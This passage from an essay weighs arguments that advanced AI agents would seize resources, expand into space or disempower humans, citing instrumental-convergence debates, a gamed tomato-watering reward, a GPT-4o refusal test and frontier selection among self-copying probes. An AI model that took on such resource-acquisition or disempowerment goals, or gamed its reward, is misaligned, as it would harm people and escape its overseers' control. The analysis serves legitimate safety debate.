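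Thorstad also discusses work by Dmitri Gallow, who found that agents with unknown goals may tend to keep their options open. Gallow doubted that this would lead them to disempower humans, since doing so would leave fewer people to interact with. In space, keeping options open would favour claiming a planet over taking it apart, because an intact planet can still be turned into a computer later. Agents would still have a reason to race for ownership, but this would weaken the idea that expansion quickly turns everything into computronium.

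Supporters can reply that machines may not end up with the goals their designers intend. Thorstad accepts that machines sometimes learn the wrong goals. One system, rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly unwatered, put a bucket over its head. But he sees no example close to the kind of error that would lead a machine to disempower humanity, and many known examples involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, a language model he called far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

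The refusal shows that a model can recognize the reasons against such a plan, but it is much weaker evidence of what a machine would do with laboratories, a deadline and a year without supervision. Tarsney notes that even great intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, and that it may be hard to be confident about a machine's goals before its makers release it. He is unsure how difficult it will be to give machines reliably good goals. The remaining dispute is therefore largely an empirical one about training, and theorems about randomly chosen goals can't settle it.

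Some critics expect machines to care only about the digital world and to have little use for planets. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that a mind that cared only about software would still need matter and energy to run it, just as people who want food end up making spoons, plastic and chemical plants without loving any of these for their own sake. This is a good answer to the claim that such a mind would have no interest in matter, but how much it would want depends on whether its digital goal has a natural end.

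### Which objections also apply to selection

Most objections to the instrumental argument concern what agents want, but selection at a frontier depends much less on that. Typical agents may have scruples about acquisition, or goals they can satisfy at home. Some may not maximize anything, but bacteria spread without maximizing anything either. Expansion continues as long as a few colonists keep spreading and their successors do the same. Dreamland would not stop it, because the machines that retired there would leave the empty stars to the others.

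The selection argument also depends on a weaker assumption about resources, since those at an oasis only have to help colonists make more seeds. Tarsney's doubt about whether resources help with every end therefore does not affect it. Moral restraint or an upper limit on utility matters only if every colonist has it and passes it on.

Thorstad's complaint that the theorems leave out the designers also applies to the selection argument, because selection would have little variety to act on if founders copied their goals almost perfectly and sent probes on a few very long flights. Both arguments also fail if probes are impractical. If probes need a lot of resources, that is a more serious problem for the instrumental argument, because an agent can decide that the next star isn't worth reaching, whereas Hanson's colonists at the front already use almost everything they have to move.

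The two arguments can also apply one after the other. A lone agent might send out probes because matter is useful, lose touch with its colonies, and be overtaken by descendants that no longer serve its goal. If it foresaw this, it would have an instrumental reason to copy its goals with extreme care or to limit how far it spread. Its reason not to expand would be stronger if it found Hanson's model more convincing.
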